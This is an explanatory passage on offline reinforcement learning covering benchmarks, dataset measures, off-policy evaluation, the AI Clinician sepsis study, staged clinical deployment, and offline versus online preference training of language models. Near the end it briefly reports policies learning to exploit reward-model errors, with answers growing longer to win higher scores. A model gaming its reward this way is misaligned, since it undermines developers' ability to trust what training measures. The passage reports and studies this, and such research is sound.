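The gains in mazes were smaller. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a pessimistic version. After 1,000 mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%. On the D4RL robot tasks, APE-V gained little or nothing over a pessimistic method. The researchers attribute this to logs that leave few distinct possibilities to choose from.

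The added assumption here is the prior. As records of an action accumulate, the posterior for that action depends less on the prior. If an action has no records and no link to other actions, its posterior is the same as its prior, and more records of other actions cannot show that the prior was wrong.

### Long simulated futures without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayesian idea to larger problems. It begins with a choice between two actions, repeated 100 times. In the logged data, the first action gave a reward of 1 in half of its trials, and the second was never tried. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always takes the first. The paper's Bayesian agent briefly tries the second, then settles on whichever looks better.

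In a simple version of this strategy, the agent tries the second action ten times and keeps it only if it yields a reward at least six times.

| Chance that the second action pays | Average total, always taking the first | Average total, trying the second |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 47 |
| 80% | 50 | 79 |

If every chance between 0 and 100% is equally likely, trying the second action averages about 60. A different prior could reverse the preference. In the paper's experiment, the range of possibilities came from 100 networks that disagreed about the second action. When networks have no records to learn from, their disagreement reflects their starting weights and design, so it isn't evidence about the action's actual reward.

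Their algorithm for longer tasks, NEUBAY, works as follows:

1. It trains 100 world models on the log.
2. It picks one model at random and a point in a logged trajectory, and lets the policy continue from there inside that model.
3. It stops the simulation when the models disagree about a step more than they do about any step in the log.
4. It trains a policy with memory on a mixture of real and simulated data, without a penalty for uncertainty.

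The simulations are unusually long, often between 64 and 512 steps. This reduces overestimation, because the learner adds up H simulated rewards before it uses a value estimate:

target = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q

With γ = 0.99, a Q that is 10 too high adds 9.5 to the target after five simulated steps, 5.3 after 64 and only 0.06 after 512. But longer simulations rely more on the world model. To limit its errors, the researchers used a form of normalisation that caps how far a predicted state can move in one step. When they stopped simulations earlier, once disagreement reached a level that a tenth of the logged steps exceed, the average score on 12 walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and value estimates rose far above actual returns.

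| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL, mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the hand and the mazes, the comparison covers only methods with a world model. NEUBAY set the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour and on 5 of the 7 with better behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. On one narrow dataset, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

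These results show that a learner can remain competitive without an explicit penalty. They are weaker evidence that adapting during use helps. A version of NEUBAY without memory scored 75.8 on the 12 D4RL walking tasks and slightly beat the full version on the NeoRL ones, although it failed almost completely in the mazes. NEUBAY also still limits its reliance on its models by ending simulations where their predictions disagree. As in earlier benchmark studies, Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment.

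### Learning after deployment

In September 2026, several of the same researchers argued for changing the goal of offline learning. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose that when a policy will keep interacting with the world, offline training should prepare it to improve. They want the policy to remember what has happened, explore uncertain actions, and correct early mistakes. It can improve through memory alone, through planning, or through updates to the network during use.

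They object to strong pessimism mainly because it can make good actions hard to recover. If training leaves a useful action with a probability of 5%, the policy will try it after 20 decisions on average, but if training pushes the probability down to 0.01%, that will take 10,000 decisions. Their position allows some pessimism as long as the policy can still change course.

They would also change how researchers score policies, by adding up returns over several episodes in the same environment. A fixed policy that earns 10 in each of five episodes totals 50. One that earns 6, 9, 12, 12 and 12 totals 51, but would rank well behind if only the first episode were scored. According to the paper, few benchmarks measure this kind of improvement, and there is little theory for such policies.

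A policy may learn how to experiment from a fixed log if the log contains experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert that first intervened on a system to find out what caused what, then used the answer to reach a goal. In tests, the agents discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Similarly, a medical log might show doctors giving a small test dose, watching for a reaction and then deciding on the full dose. A policy that copies this procedure could handle an allergy that no logged patient had.

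A policy can rightly go beyond its data when it has learned a procedure for finding things out, because the procedure can uncover facts that nobody has recorded. This assumes that the procedure still works in the new situation. The log can show that test doses gave timely warnings for past drugs, but not that they will for a drug whose harm appears a month later.

This is consistent with the premise that a learner needs new trials to correct its errors. An adaptive policy runs those trials after deployment, on the people or machines it serves.

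### When the first mistake is costly

Whether those trials are acceptable depends on how much harm a failed one can do. In the driving example, trying the side street saves five minutes on average. If it also adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of a serious accident, trying it is worthwhile only if the driver would accept such an accident in exchange for about 5,000 minutes, or three and a half days. Few drivers would. Remembering the failure can't undo the accident, just as asking an expert can't help once a car has gone over a cliff.

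A Bayesian learner averages over the environments in its prior, so it takes a risk into account only if the risk occurs in some of them. If the prior contains only straight lines, the threshold at dose 3.5 has probability zero, and the learner would assign no risk to dose 4.

Feedback must also arrive in time and reach every copy of the policy that could use it. A policy can respond within the hour if a patient's blood pressure falls, but if the outcome is survival after 90 days, the feedback can only help later patients. If a thousand hospitals use copies of the same policy that do not share feedback, each copy can learn only from its own mistakes.

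In their position paper, Ni and colleagues accept that caution suits high-stakes settings, and suggest that adaptive policies can remain risk-averse while using new evidence. A hospital might allow exploration among doses that doctors already consider safe and forbid it above dose 3. The boundary would come from the doctors' knowledge of the drug, and the policy could learn freely within it.

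## Testing an offline policy before anyone relies on it

A policy needs testing before doctors use it to treat anyone, even if it can choose only among doses they consider safe. Researchers usually test a policy by training it on a log, running it in a simulator and recording its score. A hospital has no simulator that reliably predicts how patients will respond, so it has to estimate the policy's value from records and then introduce the policy in small, supervised steps.

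### One robot, several logs

With a simulator, researchers can hold the task and the algorithm fixed and change only the log. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, provide several logs for each of their walking robots, most of them a million steps long:

- Random data come from a policy whose network still has its random starting weights.
- Medium data come from an agent that trained online and stopped partway.
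- Medium-replay data contain everything that agent did on the way to the medium level.
- Expert data come from a fully trained agent.
- Medium-expert data mix medium and expert data in equal parts.

The labels are imprecise. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) puts the medium level at about a third of the expert's performance, but in the returns listed in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), it ranges from 40% to 58%, depending on the robot. A log with a low average return can also contain good trajectories. The hopping robot's medium-replay log has an average return of 467, but its best trajectory earned 3,193, not far below the expert's average of 3,511.

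These are the 2020 scores for the simulated cheetah, where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an online algorithm with no protection against unfamiliar actions. Here it learned from the log alone.

| Log | Copying | SAC | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 30.5 | 2.2 | 35.4 |
| Medium | 36.1 | −4.3 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Medium-expert | 35.8 | 1.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 |

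SAC did nearly as well as CQL on a log of random actions but failed on a log with a million steps of expert behaviour. BCQ, which stays close to logged actions, showed the opposite pattern. Each score averages only three training runs, but the differences are large. Testing on only one log would have given a misleading ranking of these algorithms.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) adds 85 datasets that test particular abilities, such as stitching and handling randomness. The learner gets no rewards and must learn to reach any state it is given as a goal. The table shows success rates, in percent, for a four-legged robot crossing a large maze. CRL learns the value of the logged behaviour and improves on that behaviour once. HIQL bootstraps, and uses one policy to choose waypoints and another to walk to them.

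| Log | Copying | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trips by a noisy expert | 24 | 83 | 91 |
| Trips of at most four cells | 3 | 11 | 67 |
| Random wandering | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Long trips, maze with random teleporters | 26 | 53 | 42 |

HIQL was much better at joining short trips, but it lost its lead when teleporters sent the robot to a randomly chosen exit and one of the exits was a dead end. Park and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards lucky outcomes. No method they tested succeeded more than 10% of the time with the wandering log, even though it covered the maze widely, which suggests that wide coverage helps little when a method cannot assemble a long route from fragments.

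Too little noise in the logged data can also hurt a policy. In a basic cube pick-and-place task, success fell from 99% to 6% when the logged expert acted without any noise.

The choice of test goals can also affect which method scores higher. On D4RL's version of the large maze, which tests a single goal, a method called GCIQL scored 64 and another called QRL scored 37. On OGBench's version, which tests five goals, QRL scored 75 and GCIQL scored 34. The logs also differed, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

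OGBench has since also become a common test for ordinary reward-maximising methods. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) fixes one goal per task, adds rewards for that goal to the logged data, and uses 50 such tasks as its standard set.

### Measuring the log itself

If results depend so much on the log, it would help to measure a log before training on it. Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose two measures:

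coverage = different state-action pairs in the log / different pairs in a reference log of the same size

quality = (log's average return − random policy's average) / (expert's average − random policy's average)

The reference log records everything an online learner did during training. If it contains 50,000 different state-action pairs and the log being measured contains 20,000, coverage is 0.4. If the average return is 10 for a random policy, 110 for an expert and 60 for the log being measured, quality is 0.5.

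In one study, researchers created 150 logs from six small, deterministic environments and trained nine algorithms on each log five times, which produced 6,750 policies. Methods that copy the logged behavior did better as the quality of that behavior rose. Q-learning methods without offline safeguards needed logs with high coverage. BCQ, CQL and a similar method did well when a log had high quality, high coverage, or moderate levels of both.

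Other studies mostly agree. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that unprotected Q-learning needed coverage even when the logged rewards were high, whereas CQL gained little from more coverage. In games with very many players, *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) found that coverage predicted performance much better than quality did, except when logs were fully random or fully expert. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports the same for scheduling jobs on machines, and links it to the problem's rewards matching the true objective exactly and its trajectories all having the same length. Results may differ for problems without these features.

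A count of distinct pairs does not show where they are. Two logs can each contain 20,000 distinct pairs even if one log's pairs lie along the route to the goal and the other's lie in a distant corner. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* warns that neither measure shows whether a log has enough data around the states a good policy would use. The count is also uninformative for continuous measurements such as blood pressure, because nearly every recorded pair is unique, so someone has to decide first which patients count as alike.

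Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, took the idea further and designed logs for coverage. Their method has three steps:

1. An agent explores for a million steps without any reward, for example by seeking states it has rarely visited or cannot yet predict.
2. The researchers choose a task and calculate the reward for every logged step.
3. An offline algorithm learns the task from the log.

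TD3, an online algorithm with no offline safeguards, usually beat three specialised offline methods on these logs, including CQL and TD3+BC. In one comparison, TD3 learned four tasks for a simulated walker from either exploratory data or the training record of an agent that had practised standing. Its average score was 106% higher with the exploratory data.

Exploration can also collect the wrong data. Policies for making the cheetah run performed well below the best possible level, probably because the explorer rarely reached high speeds. With a robot arm, random movements produced better data than any deliberate exploration method, since the explorers spent too long in positions outside the workspace. The method also moves the risk of exploring to data collection, which is acceptable for a simulated robot that can fall over repeatedly, but not for a patient who could be harmed.

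### High scores for other reasons

Xiao and colleagues object that most benchmark successes come from logs of noisy, nearly optimal policies, which they say steers researchers towards algorithms that exploit such logs. They also cite Qin and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks omit an obvious comparison, the logging policy without its noise. In the earlier example of a 20-step path, a logging policy that was right 90% of the time at each step finished 12% of its trajectories. A learner that always picks the most common action would finish every time, but an engineer could get the same improvement by switching off the logging policy's noise.

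A policy can score well even when it is trained on the wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many logs, offline methods still learned good policies. On the hopping robot's logs, policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than copying, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

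Their explanation combines pessimism with the way the data were collected. The recording stops when the robot falls, so long trajectories are mostly those in which it stayed upright. A pessimistic learner avoids situations that lead out of the data, so it has to keep hopping to stay within the data for as long as possible, whatever the rewards.

A good score on such a log is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can use rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. If an algorithm scores 80 with the true rewards and 75 with every reward set to zero, the true rewards account for only 5 points.

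The effect can be useful when the log contains only safe behaviour, but a log's bias can also favour the wrong behaviour. In hospital data, a short record may mean that a patient recovered quickly, in which case a preference for long records would be harmful. The finding also qualifies the advice to collect varied data. Wider coverage raises the best score a learner can reach with a correct reward, but makes the learner more vulnerable to a wrong one.

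An average score can also hide the errors that matter most to a user. Durkin and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor and generated logs by running conventional controllers with randomly varied settings. Policies trained by copying the logged actions or with IQL had trouble near the target conditions and could settle slightly away from them. The researchers then trained a second network on the logs to estimate the penalty for each action, and used it to adjust the policies' actions during operation. With this correction, the policies could outperform conventional control and remained stable during start-up and both types of product change. These results also come from a simulator, and the correction can only be as reliable as the penalty estimates in the conditions the reactor reaches.

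### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data collected under another. Importance weighting, the classic method, gives more weight to logged trajectories that the new policy would have produced more often. For a trajectory with actions a₀, a₁, and so on, the weight is

w = the product, over all steps t, of π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the new policy and β the behaviour policy. The probabilities of the first state and of each transition are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the evaluator needs no model of the environment. The estimate is the average of w × G over the log, where G is each trajectory's return.

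In the example where doctors give a treatment with a 90% success rate to only 10% of patients, a log of 1,000 patients contains about 100 who received it, about 90 of whom recovered. To evaluate a policy that always gives this treatment, we weight each of the 100 by 1/0.1 = 10 and everyone else by 0. The estimate is 90 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.9, which matches the treatment's true success rate.

The method fails when there are many steps. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the behaviour policy takes the same action half the time at each of 20 steps. The chance that a logged trajectory matches the new policy at every step is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so a log of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing a match. Without a match, the estimate is 0. A single match has a weight of about a million, so if its return is 1, the estimate averaged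 over the 10,000 trajectories is about 105, even though no policy could earn more than 1. The estimates would average out to the right answer over many logs, but an evaluator has only one.

Statistical bootstrapping, the usual way of calculating an interval, can make this worse. It draws many new samples from the log and measures how much the estimate varies among them. (It is unrelated to the bootstrapping of value estimates.) If the log has no full match, neither does any sample, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and looks like perfect certainty.

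Two common modifications help somewhat. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of records, which keeps the estimate within the range of returns in the log. But if only one record matches, the estimate is just that patient's outcome. The other modification weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. In the example, a reward after five steps has about 313 matching records, which is enough for a useful estimate. This second method doesn't help if the outcome being measured is survival at the end.

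Policies close to the behaviour policy are much easier to evaluate from the log, because more of the records match what they would do. If the two policies agree 95% of the time at each step, about 3,600 of the 10,000 records match the new policy's choices at every step.

Effective sample size measures how many records an estimate really rests on:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

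If 9,990 records have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 12. With 12 patients, a survival rate of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 3,600 patients.

The effective sample size can be high even when the log has no data on most of the policy's decisions. Suppose doctors always gave treatment A, and the new policy gives A to 40% of patients and the untried treatment C to the rest. Every record has the same weight, 0.4, so the effective sample size equals the number of records in the log, although none of them involves treatment C. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which is 0.4 when it should be close to 1.

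Calculating the weights also requires the behaviour policy's probabilities. A company that logs its own program's decisions can record them, but when the decisions were made by doctors, somebody has to estimate them. If each estimated probability is 10% too low, the weight of a 20-step trajectory is about eight times too high.

### Estimates that fill the gaps

Other methods avoid extreme weights by predicting what the log lacks. A model-based estimate runs the new policy in a learned model of the environment and averages the simulated returns. Fitted evaluation trains a value network with the target

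r + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the new policy would take)

This target has no maximum, so the evaluation does not itself select actions with overestimated values. But it still needs values for the new policy's actions, including those missing from the log. If the policy takes untried actions in 20% of cases and the network overestimates their values by 5, the average estimate for that decision is 1 too high. The estimate may be stable but wrong, because a network can produce the same error every time.

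Doubly robust estimates combine the approaches by starting with a predicted value and correcting it with weighted records. If a model predicts 80% survival on a treatment but only 70% of comparable logged patients survived on it, the correction removes the extra 10 points. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either the predictions or the weights are right. An untried treatment has no records, so its prediction stays uncorrected.

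These weaknesses were one reason Fu and colleagues chose simulators over real data for D4RL. They cite a 2017 ad placement contest that relied on off-policy evaluation. Although the dataset was unusually large, the estimates varied too much to distinguish the top entries from the baseline.

### Choosing among candidate policies

Training usually produces many policies, because every algorithm has settings such as the strength of its penalty. Researchers often run each candidate in the simulator and report the best. If they try 20 settings for 100 episodes each, they use 2,000 episodes of interaction to choose a policy that was meant to be learned without any. Doing the same in a hospital would mean treating 2,000 patients with unproven policies.

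The same thing happens when researchers choose when to stop training. Schweighofer and colleagues ran their policies in the environment at regular intervals and scored the best version. This is a reasonable way to study how good a policy a log can produce, but it does not show how well someone without access to the environment would do.

Reporting the best score among several policies also overstates how good the chosen policy is, an effect called the optimiser's curse. If 20 policies are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. Testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes this inflation, but the policy still has the advantage of having been selected through interaction.

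Fu and colleagues proposed choosing settings on some tasks and reporting scores on others. A researcher might tune an algorithm on the cheetah and apply the same settings to the hopping robot. A hospital could likewise tune on a simulated ward, but the best settings for the simulation may not suit its patients.

The remaining option is to choose a policy by off-policy evaluation. This needs no interaction, but it favours policies whose value the evaluation overestimates. Using one part of the log to choose and another for the final estimate protects against policies that scored well by chance, but not against errors that affect both parts, such as those caused by an unrecorded severity measure.

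### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to evaluate an offline policy for patients shows how these problems combine. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Each treatment had five dose levels, so the policy chose from 25 combinations every four hours, for up to 72 hours. The reward came only at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

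The researchers trained 500 candidate models on records from one Boston hospital. They estimated each model's value using weighted importance sampling on patients kept out of training, and picked the model with the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on more than 79,000 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

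Choosing the model by the lower limit and testing it on other hospitals were sensible precautions, because they reduce the risk that it scored best of 500 only by luck. The size of the second database is less reassuring, because few treatment courses may match the model's recommendations throughout. A full 72-hour course has 18 decisions. If doctors chose the recommended combination 70% of the time, only about 130 of 79,000 such courses would match at every decision, and with 50% agreement the expected number would be 0.3.

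The comparison of doses can also mislead. Suppose doctors give a low dose to patients with mild illness, 10% of whom die, and a high dose to patients with severe illness, 40% of whom die. A policy that recommends the low dose for everyone matches the doctors only in the mild cases. Mortality is therefore lowest where the doses match, even if the policy would be disastrous for patients with severe illness. Adjusting for recorded severity helps, but it cannot correct for anything the doctors saw but did not record.

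In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) raise general questions: whether the learner had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients an estimate effectively rests on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in use. Komorowski and two of his colleagues on the AI Clinician were co-authors, so these open questions came partly from the system's own developers.

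Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a more direct criticism in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* They looked at the recommendations for individual patients over time and questioned whether these made clinical sense, which an average over thousands of patients cannot show. The four-hour blocks are an obvious place to look for problems, because blood-pressure drugs act within minutes and a patient can deteriorate and recover within a single block.

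A later, narrower study by the developers and their colleagues, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), examined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment, as defined by experts. On past records, the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. Retraining it with penalties for such choices made it safer still by this measure, which covers only the hazards the experts defined.

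Doctors might not catch the system's mistakes. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses for patients shown on a screen. Seeing an AI recommendation changed their prescriptions substantially, and adding a simple explanation made no further difference. A doctor who has seen the recommendation is therefore not a fully independent check on it.

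Neither this work nor the studies of the more recent vasopressin and steroid rules measured outcomes for patients treated on a policy's advice.

### From the log to the ward

A hospital with a candidate policy could start with a support audit, which counts how many similar patients received each treatment the policy recommends. The AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 dose combinations make 18,750 state-treatment pairs. Its 17,083 training patients could supply at most about 307,000 steps, an average of 16 per pair, and the actual counts were certainly uneven. An audit would find the pairs with two records or none. It should also check the states the policy would lead to, since a recommendation with plenty of records may lead to a state with very few. An audit cannot detect hidden differences between patients who look alike in the data, or show whether a well-recorded treatment works.

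Where there is enough support, the hospital should next calculate an interval estimate of the difference between the new policy and current practice. It should report the effective sample size and average weight with the interval, and check whether different evaluation methods agree. If they don't, the answer depends on the method's assumptions. Agreement is less informative, because all the methods use the same records and can share the same bias. If the interval includes serious harm, the records are not enough to conclude that the policy is safe, even if the average looks good.

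The audit and the estimate should be able to stop the project. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends a deployment gate, which keeps the policy out of use until the data reach a required level of coverage. A policy can also abstain case by case and hand unfamiliar patients back to a doctor. The combination of machine and doctor is a new policy and needs its own evaluation. If the machine hands over at 5% of steps, about 64% of 20-step courses involve at least one handover. Abstention also works only when the system detects that a case is unfamiliar, and a patient with an unrecorded allergy may look ordinary.

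In shadow running, the policy receives live data and records its recommendations, but doctors do not see them and treat patients as usual. This reveals practical faults that do not show up in past records, such as laboratory results that arrive two hours late, a monitor that reports in different units, or a patient population that has changed since the log was made. Doctors can later review the cases where the policy's recommendation differed from the treatment given and identify dangerous advice. But shadow running produces no outcomes for recommendations that nobody followed. It also cannot show how the policy would perform in the states its own choices lead to, because the states it encounters result from the doctors' decisions.

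Only a trial can show that. It might begin with a few patients and small departures from usual care, with a doctor approving each dose and stopping rules fixed in advance. If those patients do well, the hospital can allow larger departures and then assign patients at random to the policy or to usual care. Random assignment also deals with the hidden differences that no estimate from records can correct for. If doctors can overrule the policy, the trial measures how doctor and policy perform together, and its result may not hold once doctors check less carefully.

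Early stages of testing can detect only large or frequent harms. A harm that affects one patient in a thousand has about a 26% chance of appearing among the first 300 patients. A trial needs about 3,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to 27%. Even a trial of that size covers only the hospitals, patients and treatments of its time, so monitoring has to continue after the policy enters routine use.

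## Language models and robots trained with and without interaction

Trials on patients are slow and risky, but a language model can write thousands of new answers in an hour. Researchers can therefore train the same model with and without these new answers and compare the results.

A language model is a policy over text. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Each token is added to the end of the text, so the model has no unknown environment to learn about while it writes an answer. The unknown part is the reward, which measures how good the finished answer is. Many analyses therefore treat a whole answer as one action.

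### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

Developers first train a model to imitate text written by people, which gives them a reference policy, π_ref. They then collect preferences. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a note of which answer somebody preferred. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer y has a hidden reward r(y) and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

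People prefer the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

Online training from such preferences usually works as follows:

1. A reward model learns to predict the preferences.
2. The language model writes new answers.
3. The reward model scores them, and the policy moves towards answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref.
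4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the updated policy.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers that the new policy writes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor new answers. It trains the policy on the logged pairs by minimising

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

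Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how strongly the policy keeps to the reference. The loss depends only on how the two logged answers compare with each other. In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the log compares only two of them:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Answer missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
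| Reference policy | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Policy A | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Policy B | 10% | 5% | 85% |

Policies A and B have the same loss because both make the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one. If the third answer is terrible, B is a terrible policy, but the log contains no evidence of that. An online learner with policy B would write the third answer most of the time, and the reward model would score it.

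### The same preferences with fresh answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with nearly everything else equal. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of human judges, relabelled four public datasets. Both learners started from the same policy, minimised the same loss (a close relative of DPO's) and relied on the same labelled pairs. The offline learner trained directly on those pairs. The online learner trained on pairs of its own new answers, and a smaller preference model, trained on the labelled pairs, chose the better answer in each new pair.

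The online learner thus received no new information about the judge's preferences. It still won more comparisons than the offline learner at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarising and helpfulness than for general chat and harmlessness. Better tuning does not explain the lead, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner. They then tested five other explanations.

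| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more answers | Train offline on all the pairs the online learner had produced, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on the chat dataset |
| The logged answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
| The offline policy is a poor judge of pairs | Compare its accuracy as a judge with the quality of its answers | Little correlation |
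| A loss that contrasts two answers is at fault | Imitate the winning answers instead | A gap remained, except on the chat dataset |
| The networks are too small | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The first test repeats the paired-learner experiment from Atari with text. The result is evidence against coverage as the whole explanation, but does not rule it out. When the learners imitated winning answers, offline training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, and larger networks also made better use of the shuffled data on two of three tasks.

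Changing the data so that the starting policy wrote at least one answer in each pair did help the offline learner. A policy probably learns most from comparisons of answers it would currently write, and a fixed log covers fewer of those answers as the policy changes. The offline policies learned to pick the winner in 60 to 70% of the logged pairs. The online policies did no better than chance at this but wrote better answers.

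*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for the gap by proving that DPO needs all-policy coverage, which the paper calls global coverage. Here the reference policy generates the logged answers, each answer counts as one decision, and C is the largest concentrability coefficient of any policy. If the reference policy never generates some answer, another policy can fit the preferences almost perfectly and still put probability on that answer, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite.

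Online training needs less coverage from the reference policy. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β, so the reference has to cover only policies within that distance. The shortfall is then guaranteed to be at most on the order of C′√ε, where C′ is the coverage coefficient for those policies and ε is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's answers.

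Global coverage is unattainable in practice for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so C is at least that large. DPO often works anyway because the network generalizes to similar answers, and Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO therefore finds a good answer missing from the log. The theorem shows that the preferences alone do not guarantee this result.

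HyPO is a hybrid method that extends DPO by having the model generate fresh answers during training. It uses these answers, without scoring them, to measure and limit the KL divergence. On a summarising task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Fresh answers can therefore help even without a reward, because they show which outputs the model has made more likely. HyPO still had a lower win rate than full online training.

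### How fresh the answers need to be

Later work varied how often the model that writes the training answers is updated. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program checks each answer, and on chat, where a reward model scores it. The starting model wrote all the answers in the offline runs, while in the semi-online runs an updated copy replaced it at regular intervals. GRPO is an online method that writes a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

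| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval chat test, % won |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

In mathematics, even a new copy every 100 updates was enough to reach 58.9%. Interaction clearly helped, but it did not have to be continuous. The offline learner fell behind even though the answers in its log came from its own starting policy.

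The chat scores warrant more caution. Another language model judged the answers, and the reward model gave long answers higher scores, so answers grew longer during training. Online training on chat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on fresh attempts improves whatever the reward measures, but it may weaken other abilities.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why a few refreshes can help so much. The first batch moves the policy closer to the target. The new policy then writes more of the answers that matter, so the next batch is more informative. To reduce the error to ε, online DPO needs on the order of C log(1/ε) comparisons, while any learner limited to the starting policy's answers needs C/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 5C versus 10,000C.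 The proof assumes that the judge's labels follow the true preferences and that the policy has a simple form with known features. It also requires a first batch on the order of C, so improving a very poor starting policy still takes many comparisons.

When a fixed reward model scores the outputs, its mistakes matter more in online training. *CroCo* (2026) reports a case in which offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit features that the reward model scores too highly. This is the same optimiser's curse, with a reward model instead of a value network. Tang and colleagues saw a milder form in both online and offline training, where the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*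 (2026) suggests updating the reward model as the policy changes. Unless somebody collects new human judgements, the learner is interacting only with a model of people's preferences.

### Interaction without exploration

Mathematics and programming avoid this problem, since a program can check each new answer. Even there, a learner may only practise what it can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is mostly what happens. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with a success rate of p per attempt, the chance is

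pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

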